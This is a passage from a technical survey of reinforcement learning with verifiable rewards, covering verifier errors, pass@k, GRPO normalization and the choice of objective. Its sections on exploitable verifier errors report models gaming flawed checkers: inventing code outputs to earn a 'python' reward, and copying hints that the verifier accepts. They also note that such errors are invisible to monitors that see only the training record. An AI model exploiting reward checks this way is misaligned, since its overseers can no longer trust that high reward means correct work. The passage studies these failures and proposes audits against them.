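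Those last runs used real reward models. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated their error rates on a fifth of the data, with half of the correct solutions deliberately altered. With Dr. GRPO, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K. On APPS, a set of programming problems, it added 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama. Without the correction, both models reached a lower accuracy when trained with the reward model that had the higher J (0.59 against 0.46), so J alone didn't predict which of these verifiers was better for training.

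### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A model can't learn to trigger a verifier's random errors, because nothing in its answers causes them. Systematic errors depend on the answer or the question. For example, if a verifier accepts every answer containing a certain word, training can make that word more common, so the verifier's error rates change as the model does.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds on sums of several decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO and added errors to an exact verifier. The models answered about 21 and 16 percent of questions correctly before training. The table gives their accuracy afterwards, in percent.

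| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

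The "python" verifier accepts every correct answer, so its true-positive rate is 1 and J cannot be negative. Accuracy still fell almost to zero, which the theory of random errors rules out when J is not negative (own calculation).

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference between the two words to the behavior that accompanies each. Answers beginning with "Certainly" usually went on to solve the problem. Answers mentioning Python tended to contain code followed by an invented output, so rewarding the word also rewarded making up the result. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models didn't exploit the error. An invented result then scored about 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always scored 1.

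A model can also improve when the verifier's initial error rates suggest it won't. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so J began close to zero, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study wrong answers that a fixed verifier always accepts. They divide answers into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected errors, and assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Correct answers and accepted errors get the same reward, so p alone no longer describes training. Let h be the probability of an accepted error.

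In the idealized rounds of the success recursion, all accepted answers gain probability by the same factor, so the ratio of correct answers (p) to accepted errors (h) stays the same as in the reference model. The success probability never collapses, but it can't exceed p_ref/(p_ref + h_ref), where p_ref and h_ref are the reference model's values. If the reference model gives 20 percent correct answers and 30 percent accepted errors, the limit is 0.4 (own calculation).

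Gradient steps can do worse. Moya and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, one of each kind, each with its own logit. Gradient ascent on the acceptance rate changes the log of the ratio h/p at the speed

(1 − p − h)·(h − p).

The more common accepted answer therefore becomes more common relative to the other. If the model again starts with 20 percent correct answers and 30 percent accepted errors, its success probability rises to 0.28 as the verifier's acceptance rate rises to 85 percent. The success probability then falls, reaching 0.14 when the verifier accepts 99.5 percent of answers, and continues towards zero. J is positive throughout. Standard-deviation normalization changes how fast the model follows this path, but not the path itself (own calculation).

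For general models, Moya and colleagues show that the growth of h/p depends on two terms. The first is never negative and is proportional to the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The second depends on how the model generalizes. It is positive if changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct answers. If it is negative, it can outweigh the first term and make accepted errors rarer relative to correct answers.

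They tested this by training Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right but the earlier digits wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent accepted errors and 40 percent rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2 percent were correct. In the three-answer example, equal shares of correct answers and accepted errors would stay equal, so copying the hint was probably easier for the model to learn than applying the rules.

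The gradient correction for random errors can't fix this, since it gives every accepted answer the same corrected mark. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record, including the reward curve, would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct, so no monitor that uses only this record can reliably detect the errors. Knowledge of the task can still help, because it may rule out some answers that the verifier accepts.

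*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines another systematic error, wrong answer keys. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. A correction designed for random errors failed even when given the true error rates.

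Moya and colleagues instead use audits, which reveal whether selected accepted answers are really correct. Their method adds a step that lowers the probability of the errors found. Before taking this step, it removes any part that would change how fast the acceptance rate grows, so a fall in accepted errors has to come with an equal rise in correct answers. On the digit task, accuracy reached 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them. Nearly all the errors on this task probably came from copying the hint, so a few audits could correct many answers. A verifier with many unrelated weaknesses would probably need more audits.

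## Which correct answers gain probability, and can new ones appear?

Even when the verifier makes no mistakes, some correct answers can lose probability to others while the success probability p rises, because p is the total probability of all correct answers. The kind of update determines which correct answers gain probability.

### Two correct answers under two rules

Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.10, another with 0.05, and a single wrong answer with 0.85. In the first round with β = 2, Mroueh's exact update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 2.78, to 0.28 and 0.14 (own calculation). The first remains twice as likely as the second in all further rounds. The ratio also stays the same if the penalty is toward the previous policy.

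Gradient steps raise the probability of the more common correct answer relative to the less common one. Suppose each answer has its own logit and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The average step then changes an answer's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Both correct answers have an advantage of 2.38, but their probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05, so their logits rise at rates of 0.24 and 0.12. The table compares the two rules at equal values of p (own calculation).

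| p | Exact update: common and rare correct answer | Gradient steps: common and rare correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.10 and 0.05 |
| 0.42 | 0.28 and 0.14 | 0.31 and 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0.47 and 0.23 | 0.57 and 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 and 0.30 | 0.79 and 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.66 and 0.33 | 0.95 and 0.04 |

Under gradient steps, the rarer correct answer gains probability at first, while the wrong answer is losing a lot of it. Later the rarer correct answer loses probability, and by p = 0.99 it is less likely than before training.

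Rad and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern. Let y be an answer's share of the total probability of correct answers, and let S be the sum of the squares of all these shares. With a perfect verifier and standard-deviation normalization, the share changes at a speed proportional to

√(p(1−p)) · y · (y − S).

A correct answer's share grows if it is above S and shrinks if it is below. In the example, S starts at 5/9, between the shares of 2/3 and 1/3. As probability concentrates, S rises until only the correct answer that was most common at the start still gains share. Answers tied for first stay tied. Wrong answers instead drift toward equal probabilities.

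The two rules differ because they measure the size of a change differently. A gradient step moves the logits in the direction that raises p fastest per unit of change. Raising the logit of a correct answer with probability 0.10 adds twice as much to p as raising that of a correct answer with probability 0.05 by the same small amount, so the step raises the more common answer's logit twice as much. The exact update measures change by the KL divergence, which depends on the ratio of new to old probability, so two answers with the same reward end up with the same ratio.

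A KL penalty toward a fixed reference model limits the winner-take-all effect. If gradient training with an exact KL penalty converges, the final policy has the exponential form of the exact update, so the correct answers have the same probabilities relative to one another as in the reference model (own calculation). But many current recipes omit this penalty, and runs with a weak one probably stop long before they converge.

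A real network doesn't have one logit per answer, so whether it favors common answers has to be tested. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) tests this on a 2024 DeepSeek model that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. They trained the model with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, sampling 32 proofs for each. For the first 800 theorems, they ranked the correct proofs by their probability before training and checked which had become more likely after it. GRPO almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs.

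He and colleagues point out that the GRPO objective doesn't favor common proofs, and attribute the bias to the optimizer. That fits the example, where both rules optimize the same reward and only the gradient steps change the shares. But the one-logit-per-answer model can't fully explain the bias. In that model, common answers gain more because the trainer samples them more often, whereas every proof in this comparison had been sampled.

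One remedy reduces the reward of a correct proof by up to a quarter if it is among the more probable proofs in its group. Another takes more gradient steps per batch, so that common proofs reach the clipping limit and later steps act on the less common ones. During one epoch, the model solved 7,707 of the theorems without training, 7,860 with ordinary GRPO, and 8,065 with both remedies and a stronger KL penalty.

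Finite groups add another way to lose rare answers. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a mixed group contains no example of a particular correct answer. If that answer has probability r, the chance is

(1−r)^G − (p−r)^G − (1−p)^G.

The first term is the chance that the answer doesn't appear, and the other two remove the unanimous groups. For the answer with r = 0.05 in the example, the result is 17 percent with two answers per group, 39 percent with eight and 19 percent with 32 (own calculation). Groups of intermediate size most often reinforce only the common answer, because very small groups are often unanimous and large ones usually include the rare answer.

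Plyusov and colleagues simulated this with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The success probability rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it was concentrated on the fewest correct answers.

### Why zero stays at zero

If p is exactly 0, none of these models can raise it, so p = 0 is called an absorbing state. The exact update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by a finite factor, which leaves a probability of zero unchanged. In the growth laws for small steps, the speed of p is a power of p(1−p), which is zero when p is 0. With sampling, a model that never produces a correct answer produces only unanimous groups, which give no update. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can reweight the reasoning a model already has but can't reliably extend it.

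In theory, training can raise even a tiny p close to 1, as long as p is not zero. If p = p_ref = 0.000001, β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, one exact round adds about 300 to log-odds of −13.8, which makes a correct answer all but certain. Small gradient steps also bring p close to 1 eventually, but reaching p = 0.5 takes about 2,000 units of time with standard-deviation normalization and about a million with mean-only normalization (own calculation).

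In practice the difference nearly disappears. At that p, a trainer who samples groups of eight would see a correct answer in about one of every 125,000 groups (own calculation). Many samplers also discard the least likely tokens at each position, which can reduce a small p to exactly 0.

If each question is treated separately, training can only move probability among answers that the model could already give. This is a precise version of the claim that reinforcement learning "only sharpens what the model already does". The result does not cover networks that generalize, where training on one question can raise the probability of answering another correctly.

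*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes one way new correct answers can appear. When a solution needs many correct steps in a row, its probability falls exponentially with the number of steps. If each of ten independent steps succeeds half the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If training on shorter problems raised each step's success rate to 90 percent, the whole solution would succeed about 35 percent of the time, even if no attempt at the long problem had ever received a reward (own calculation).

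Whether to call that a new ability depends partly on the definition, since the model could already perform every step. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the test should be whether training changes which behavior the model can reach, whatever the training method is called. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the sharpening view. It finds that training improves behavior by changing the distribution of outputs and leaves the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. But changing only the output distribution could still make a long solution reachable, as in the ten-step example.

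### Success within k attempts

The usual evidence on whether new correct answers appear comes from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its pass@k on that question is 1 − (1−p)^k. Researchers average this over a benchmark, so pass@1 is the average probability of success. With a large k, pass@k shows whether the model can solve a question at all.

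Yue, Chen and colleagues compared many trained models with their base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). The trained models solved more questions with one attempt at each (k = 1), but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve, but that distillation from a stronger model can add new reasoning patterns.

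Pass@k for a question depends only on p, not on how many different correct answers contribute to p, so the loss of rare correct answers described above can't be the direct cause of the decline. If p rose on every question, pass@k would rise at every k. Lower average pass@k therefore means that p fell on some questions. For example, if training raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 on one question and lowers it from 0.02 to 0.001 on another, average pass@1 rises from 0.26 to 0.45, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 1 to 0.61 (own calculation).

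With a perfect verifier, the exact update never takes p below p_ref, and small gradient steps without a penalty never lower p. The one-question theory therefore does not predict the decline that Yue and colleagues measured. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, makes the same point and attributes the losses to small samples combined with shared parameters. At p = 0.01, 92 percent of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Such groups contribute nothing to the update, while updates for easier questions keep changing the network and can erase the hard question's rare solutions.

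If this account is right, losses should concentrate on questions the base model rarely solves, roughly 0.2 to 10 percent of the time. Zhou found this pattern when training Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with three random seeds. Zhou then replaced the GRPO loss with a KL penalty toward the base model on every question the base model had failed in eight trial attempts. This raised both pass@1 and success at large k compared with ordinary GRPO.

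A maze experiment by Plyusov and colleagues separates the loss of alternative correct solutions from a drop in p, the probability of answering correctly. Each maze had only one correct sequence of moves, so only a drop in p could lower pass@k. Pass@k still fell early in GRPO training, which means that p had dropped on some mazes.

Their runs on Qwen2.5-7B show how much the result depends on the group size. The table gives average percentage scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the rise in negative log-likelihood of a fixed set of correct answers that were rare in the base model, so a higher number means those answers became less likely.

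| Answers per question | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Rise for rare correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9 | 70.5 | – |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

With groups of eight, pass@256 fell well below the base model's, as in Yue and colleagues' results, but with groups of two it rose above the base model's. Pass@1 was almost the same for both group sizes. Training can therefore raise pass@1 without causing sharpening, in the sense of lower pass@k at larger k.

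Plyusov and colleagues propose giving less weight to groups in which most answers are correct. With groups of eight, this raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3. But lowering the learning rate alone gave 69.2, so much of the original loss in pass@256 may have come from steps that were too large.

Training for too long has a similar effect. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs with eight answers per question. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. They argue that a fall in average pass@256 can hide gains on individual questions. Some questions that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, though more questions changed from solvable to unsolvable.

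Those newly solved questions are weaker evidence than they look, because some questions must switch between unsolved and solved, in both directions, by chance. If a model has probability p = 0.001 of answering a question correctly, it has a 77 percent chance of giving no correct answer in 256 attempts and, with no training in between, a 23 percent chance of giving at least one in the next 256 (own calculation).

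Chen and colleagues' second experiment is more persuasive. They updated the model only on questions where all eight sampled answers were wrong, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. The model could learn from these groups because the trainer scored each wrong answer −1 without subtracting the group mean. Each update therefore lowered the probability of the sampled wrong answers and left more for all other answers, including correct ones too rare to sample.

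Another approach is to supply the missing answers from outside the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. The paper's method picks 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions, and then applies GRPO, repeating the cycle three times. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the base models. This is what we would expect from the absorbing state, since the teacher's examples can raise p enough for sampling to find successes to reinforce.

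But ordinary GRPO can do better than a change of −0.5 points. On the theorems that He and colleagues held out, DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained prover proved 87.5 percent within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1 percent for the model it started from. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) lists other studies with conflicting results, including some in which prolonged training kept the trained model ahead of its base model. It also derives a bound on how often the pass@k curves of a base model and its trained version can cross.

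The results so far suggest that ordinary GRPO with small groups mostly helps on questions the model already solves fairly often, and can do harm on those it solves rarely. No pass@k experiment can establish the stronger claim that training never adds a solution, because no finite number of attempts can distinguish p = 0 from a very small p.

### Correct answers and correct reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to guess correctly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this inflates the base model's pass@k. They count an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct.

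In their theoretical argument, correct reasoning leads to a right answer with probability a, and flawed reasoning does so with probability b. In a large group, the average advantage of correct reasoning exceeds that of flawed reasoning by (a − b)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the marks. If a is greater than b, training makes correct reasoning more likely, even though the verifier checks only the final answer. The formula is the same as for a noisy verifier, because checking the final answer is an imperfect test of the reasoning, with Youden's index J = a − b (own calculation).

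To test the idea, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, using another language model to judge the reasoning several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on the stricter measure, which also requires correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME 2024 and 2025 exams up to 1,024 attempts. The effect was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

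Yue and colleagues had also checked reasoning by hand. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K questions that the base model solved, 24 had at least one answer with correct reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain all of the base model's success at large k. But it is still unclear how much guessing matters, because the manual checks cover few questions and the larger comparison relies on a judge that makes mistakes.

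The theoretical argument is also incomplete because it compares averages, and a particular flawed method can still lead to the right answer every time. Such a method earns the same reward as a sound one, so training can favor it just as it can favor the accepted errors that Moya and colleagues studied. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen. In their training run, the share of right answers backed by correct reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

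## How does dividing by the standard deviation weight easy and hard questions?

How much each question counts in training depends on how the trainer turns rewards into advantages. Davis and Recht show that training maximizes the average of h(p) over questions, where p is the probability of answering a question correctly and h is an increasing function that depends on how advantages are computed. For standard GRPO with large groups, h(p) = 2·arcsin(√p).

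### From advantages to an objective

Take one question, and suppose every correct answer has advantage A₊ and every wrong one has A₋. The average update is the average of the advantage times ∇ log π over the model's answers. Correct answers contribute A₊ times the gradient of their total probability, or A₊∇p. Wrong answers have total probability 1−p, so they contribute −A₋∇p. Adding the two gives

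average update = (A₊ − A₋) · ∇p.

If the gap A₊ − A₋ depends only on p, it is the derivative h′(p) of some function h. By the chain rule, the update is then ∇h(p), and the average update over questions is the gradient of the average of h(p). To find h, we compute the gap and integrate it.

In GRPO with a large group, the advantages √((1−p)/p) and −√(p/(1−p)) differ by 1/√(p(1−p)).

We can integrate this by substituting p = sin²ψ. Then dp = 2·sin ψ·cos ψ·dψ and √(p(1−p)) = sin ψ·cos ψ, so the integrand becomes 2 and the integral is 2ψ. Since ψ = arcsin(√p), GRPO's objective for one question is 2·arcsin(√p), which rises from 0 at p = 0 to π at p = 1.

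The same steps give the objectives of other methods. The last column shows the size of the average update in the one-logit model, where ∇p = p(1−p).

| Method | A₊ and A₋ | h(p) | Difficulty weight h′(p) | Update to one logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw marks | 1 and 0 | p | 1 | p(1−p) |
| Mean-only normalization | 1−p and −p | p | 1 | p(1−p) |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 1/p and 0 | log p | 1/p | 1−p |
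| Standard GRPO | √((1−p)/p) and −√(p/(1−p)) | 2·arcsin(√p) | 1/√(p(1−p)) | √(p(1−p)) |
| Dividing by the variance | 1/p and −1/(1−p) | log-odds | 1/(p(1−p)) | 1 |

In the version of fine-tuning that exactly matches log p, the trainer samples until it has a fixed number of correct answers, then averages ∇ log π over them. Hard questions require many samples. At p = 0.01, for example, each correct answer takes about 100 attempts.

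Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, independently derived the arcsine objective in the same month as Davis and Recht. They also show how to derive the advantages from a chosen objective. To maximize a different h, a trainer can take each answer's mark minus the group mean and multiply the difference by h′(p̂), where p̂ is the fraction of the group that is correct.

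The arcsine describes training on fresh answers, without clipping or a KL penalty. In *DeepSeekMath*'s objective for a single round, the standard deviation instead stays fixed at its old value, so the reward part is a straight line in p. The arcsine appears only when the trainer recomputes the slope of that line after every step (own calculation). Small groups change h somewhat, and so does adding a stabilizer ε to the standard deviation. Davis and Recht show that as ε grows, h looks more like p.

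### A large weight can go with a small update

The difficulty weight 1/√(p(1−p)) is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05 and p = 0.95. It is the rate at which GRPO's objective increases with p, so the same small increase in p raises the objective more than twice as much on a very hard or very easy question as on a medium one.

In the one-logit model, the size of GRPO's update changes in the opposite direction to the weight. The update is √(p(1−p)), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The weight grows towards these extremes, but ∇p shrinks faster.

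The table gives the speeds under small gradient steps for a hard question with p = 0.05 and a medium one with p = 0.5, each with its own logit (own calculation).

| Quantity | Hard question | Medium question |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, GRPO | 4.59 | 2 |
| Weight, mean-only | 1 | 1 |
| Speed of the logit, GRPO | 0.218 | 0.5 |
| Speed of the logit, mean-only | 0.048 | 0.25 |
| Speed of p, GRPO | 0.010 | 0.125 |
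| Speed of p, mean-only | 0.0023 | 0.0625 |

Under GRPO, the success probability rises about 12 times as fast on the medium question as on the hard one. With mean-only normalization, the ratio is about 28. So GRPO gives hard questions more relative weight than mean-only normalization does, but it still improves medium questions faster.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems. They used Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem to calculate the one-logit update sizes, then added them up. Problems with a success rate below 10 percent or above 90 percent account for 13.9 percent of the total under mean-only normalization and 24.7 percent under GRPO. The share from problems with a success rate between 40 and 60 percent falls from 22.8 to 17.5 percent. These figures assume very large groups, and the shift is smaller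 with groups of eight.

They also simulated training on 6,000 separate one-logit questions whose starting difficulties came from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the average success probability on the hardest quarter of questions was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with mean-only normalization. Part of that difference may come from GRPO's larger steps.

### Is the weighting a bias?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) called the effect a "question-level difficulty bias" in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced Dr. GRPO. They point out that reinforcement learning researchers usually normalize advantages over a whole batch. Dividing every advantage in a batch by the same number does not change the questions' relative weights. GRPO changes these weights because it divides by a different number for each question.

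It is fair to call this weighting a "bias" if the goal is to maximize the average success probability, because every question should then have weight 1, and GRPO's weights differ from that by a known factor. But average success on the training questions is a proxy for performance on new ones, so a biased weighting isn't necessarily harmful.

Statisticians have long used the arcsine as a variance-stabilizing transform. When a trainer estimates p from M answers, the variance of the estimate is p(1−p)/M, which depends on p. On the scale of 2·arcsin(√p), the variance is about 1/M for every p. With 100 answers, the standard error of p is 0.05 at p = 0.5 and 0.022 at p = 0.05, but on the arcsine scale it is about 0.1 in both cases (own calculation). A gain of one standard error therefore counts about equally on every question. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note this connection but leave open whether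 it makes training more stable.

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand et al., 2026) describes the same property geometrically. The points (√p, √(1−p)) form a quarter circle, and arcsin(√p) is the length of the arc from the point where p = 0. GRPO gives equal weight to equal lengths of arc. Going from p = 0.01 to 0.10 covers about the same length as going from 0.50 to 0.71 (own calculation). So whether the weights look uneven depends on the scale we use to measure progress.

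Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) offer a different defense of the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, treating it as a way of choosing a separate step size for each question. The higher a function's curvature, meaning the faster its gradient changes, the shorter a gradient step must be to be safe. For a simple class of models with one correct answer per question, they show that the curvature of p is at most proportional to the variance, p(1−p). This would suggest dividing by the variance, but the curvature can grow during a step, and their bound over the region a step covers is proportional to the standard deviation. Steps can therefore be longer on questions with a small standard deviation, and GRPO's division lengthens them by the right factor.

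The guarantee for GRPO is better than the one for unnormalized training if the standard deviation, averaged over questions and steps, is below 0.4. The standard deviation is 0.4 at p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 and higher between them, so the condition fails if most questions stay near p = 0.5. The proof also assumes that training on one question doesn't interfere with another. Both guarantees are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't prove that GRPO is faster.

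Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer another function to h(p) = p. They compare the argument over GRPO with the choice between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task. Any increasing h is largest at p = 1, so a model flexible enough to answer every question perfectly would reach the same optimum under every such h.

### The case for log p

Tajwar and colleagues disagree in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They argue that log p is the principled choice, because training by maximum likelihood, the standard method in supervised learning, maximizes the logarithm of the probability of the right output. They also relate log p to repeated attempts through the series

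log p = −(1−p) − (1−p)²/2 − (1−p)³/3 − …

The term (1−p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Maximizing log p therefore improves pass@k for every k, with weight 1/k, whereas plain policy gradient keeps only the k = 1 term.

Davis and Recht objected that log p is a true likelihood only when a question has a single correct answer. Tajwar and colleagues avoid this problem by counting all solutions that end in the same final answer as one output. That works well for a math problem with one numerical result, but less well for programming, where many different programs are correct and the "output" is that the tests pass. *CurveRL* (2026), which chooses weights from the distribution of success rates across questions, calls the use of maximum likelihood here heuristic.

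Compared with GRPO's arcsine, log p gives more weight to hard questions and less to easy ones. The two weights are equal at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, log p's weight is 100 and GRPO's is 10, while at p = 0.99, log p's is 1.01 and GRPO's is again 10. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that GRPO's high weight near p = 1 may contribute to the decline in pass@k when a dataset contains many easy questions. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) also criticizes GRPO for overemphasizing questions the model has already solved.

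A trainer can also remove the extra weight on easy questions by sampling them less often, since a question's sampling frequency multiplies its weight. Moonshot AI sampled questions for Kimi K1.5 in proportion to 1−p. With GRPO's advantages, this sampling gives each question the weight √((1−p)/p), which falls to zero as p approaches 1. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the corresponding objective is arcsin(√p) + √(p(1−p)). Sampling in proportion to √(p(1−p)) would cancel GRPO's weighting and restore the objective h(p) = p (own calculation).

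### When the choice matters

The shared optimum matters little if the model can't reach it. Suppose a model can't tell three kinds of question apart. The right answer is X for 40 percent of the questions, Y for 30 percent and Z for 30 percent. The model has to use one set of probabilities for every question, and the best set depends on h (own calculation).

| Objective | Chances of answering X, Y and Z | Success with one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
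|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1, 0, 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 2·arcsin(√p) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 38% | 79% |
| log-odds | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 35% | 97% |
| log p | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 34% | 98% |

Average success is two points lower with GRPO here because it so heavily weights raising success on the other two kinds of question above zero. This trade-off is a large improvement for a user who can check ten answers, though anyone who measures only first attempts would call it a bias. A real model can distinguish most of its training questions, so the effect should usually be much smaller.

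The choice also matters when training stops early. The next table gives the time needed in the one-logit model, with learning rates set so that all four methods take the same step at p = 0.5 (own calculation).

| Change in p | h = p | 2·arcsin(√p) | log p | log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.001 to 0.5 | 1,013 | 126 | 16 | 28 |
| From 0.5 to 0.99 | 108 | 39 | 205 | 18 |

The log p objective is by far the fastest of the first three on hard questions, but the slowest at making a fairly reliable answer very reliable. GRPO's extra weight near p = 1 therefore helps if the model has to be right nearly every time, but is of little use if the aim is to solve new questions.

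Experiments by Tajwar and colleagues fit the left side of this picture. Tajwar and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet with a reward of 1 for the right category. ImageNet has about a thousand categories, so an untrained model is right about once in a thousand guesses. Plain policy gradient made no meaningful progress even with many samples per image, while directly maximizing log p steadily improved the classifier.

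They also trained a 360-million-parameter language model on GSM8K for up to 50 epochs, using an approximation to log p that averages over the correct answers in each group. GRPO improved faster at first and peaked after about 10 epochs. The log p method overtook it at around 30 epochs and ended higher. On Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the log p method matched or beat GRPO's pass@1 on four math benchmarks, and its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of eight comparisons. These results are good evidence that h matters in practice, but they don't show whether the benefit comes from weighting hard questions more or easy ones less, because switching from GRPO to log p does both.

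The function h also matters because questions share parameters, so an update that helps on one question can hurt on another. Suppose an update would raise p from 0.95 to 0.96 on an easy question and lower it from 0.50 to 0.48 on a medium one. The average success probability falls, but GRPO's objective rises, because h increases by about 0.048 on the easy question and decreases by only about 0.040 on the medium one (own calculation).

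A KL penalty makes h matter even for one question. Without a penalty, every increasing h favors p = 1. With one, the reward and the penalty balance where

log-odds of p = log-odds of p_ref + h′(p)/β.

For GRPO, this is the fixed-point equation of the success recursion, apart from the stabilizer. With p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1, if training takes small gradient steps from the reference model, the probability of a correct answer would settle at 0.40 for h = p, 0.58 for h = log p and 0.68 for GRPO (own calculation).

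### A KL term inside the reward

The formula for GRPO's objective assumes that only the mark is normalized. If the trainer subtracts the KL penalty from each answer's reward first, dividing by the standard deviation rescales the penalty too. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that subtracting the penalty first is equivalent to maximizing h(p) minus a penalty only if h is a straight line. The equivalence therefore fails for GRPO, where h is an arcsine.

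When the penalty is small compared with the spread of the marks, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the penalty by about 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. The amplification is worse when all the marks in a group are equal. The only differences in reward then come from the penalty, and its strength β cancels in the division, so even a tiny penalty produces advantages as large as those in a group with mixed marks (own calculation).

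In the paper's experiments, GRPO collapsed on all three Qwen3 models (1.7 to 30 billion parameters) when the penalty was in the reward, but trained normally when it was in the loss. The amplified penalty in unanimous groups is a plausible cause, since these groups become more common as the model improves.

### Rewards with more than two values

When answers are marked only right or wrong, dividing by the standard deviation changes the length of the average update for a question but not its direction. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves this for groups of two or more answers, and gives an example with three possible rewards in which the direction does change.

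A model chooses among three answers, each with its own logit and a probability of one third. The rewards are 0, 1 and 3, so the average reward is 4/3. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the three logits is proportional to

(−4, −1, 5).

The middle answer scores below average, so its logit should fall. Now sample groups of two and standardize. In any pair with different rewards, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether they differ by 1 or by 3. The answer worth 3 wins both of its possible comparisons, the answer worth 0 loses both, and the middle one wins one and loses one. The average update is proportional to

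(−2, 0, 2),

so the middle answer's logit doesn't move. Standardizing has thrown away the sizes of the differences and kept only their order.

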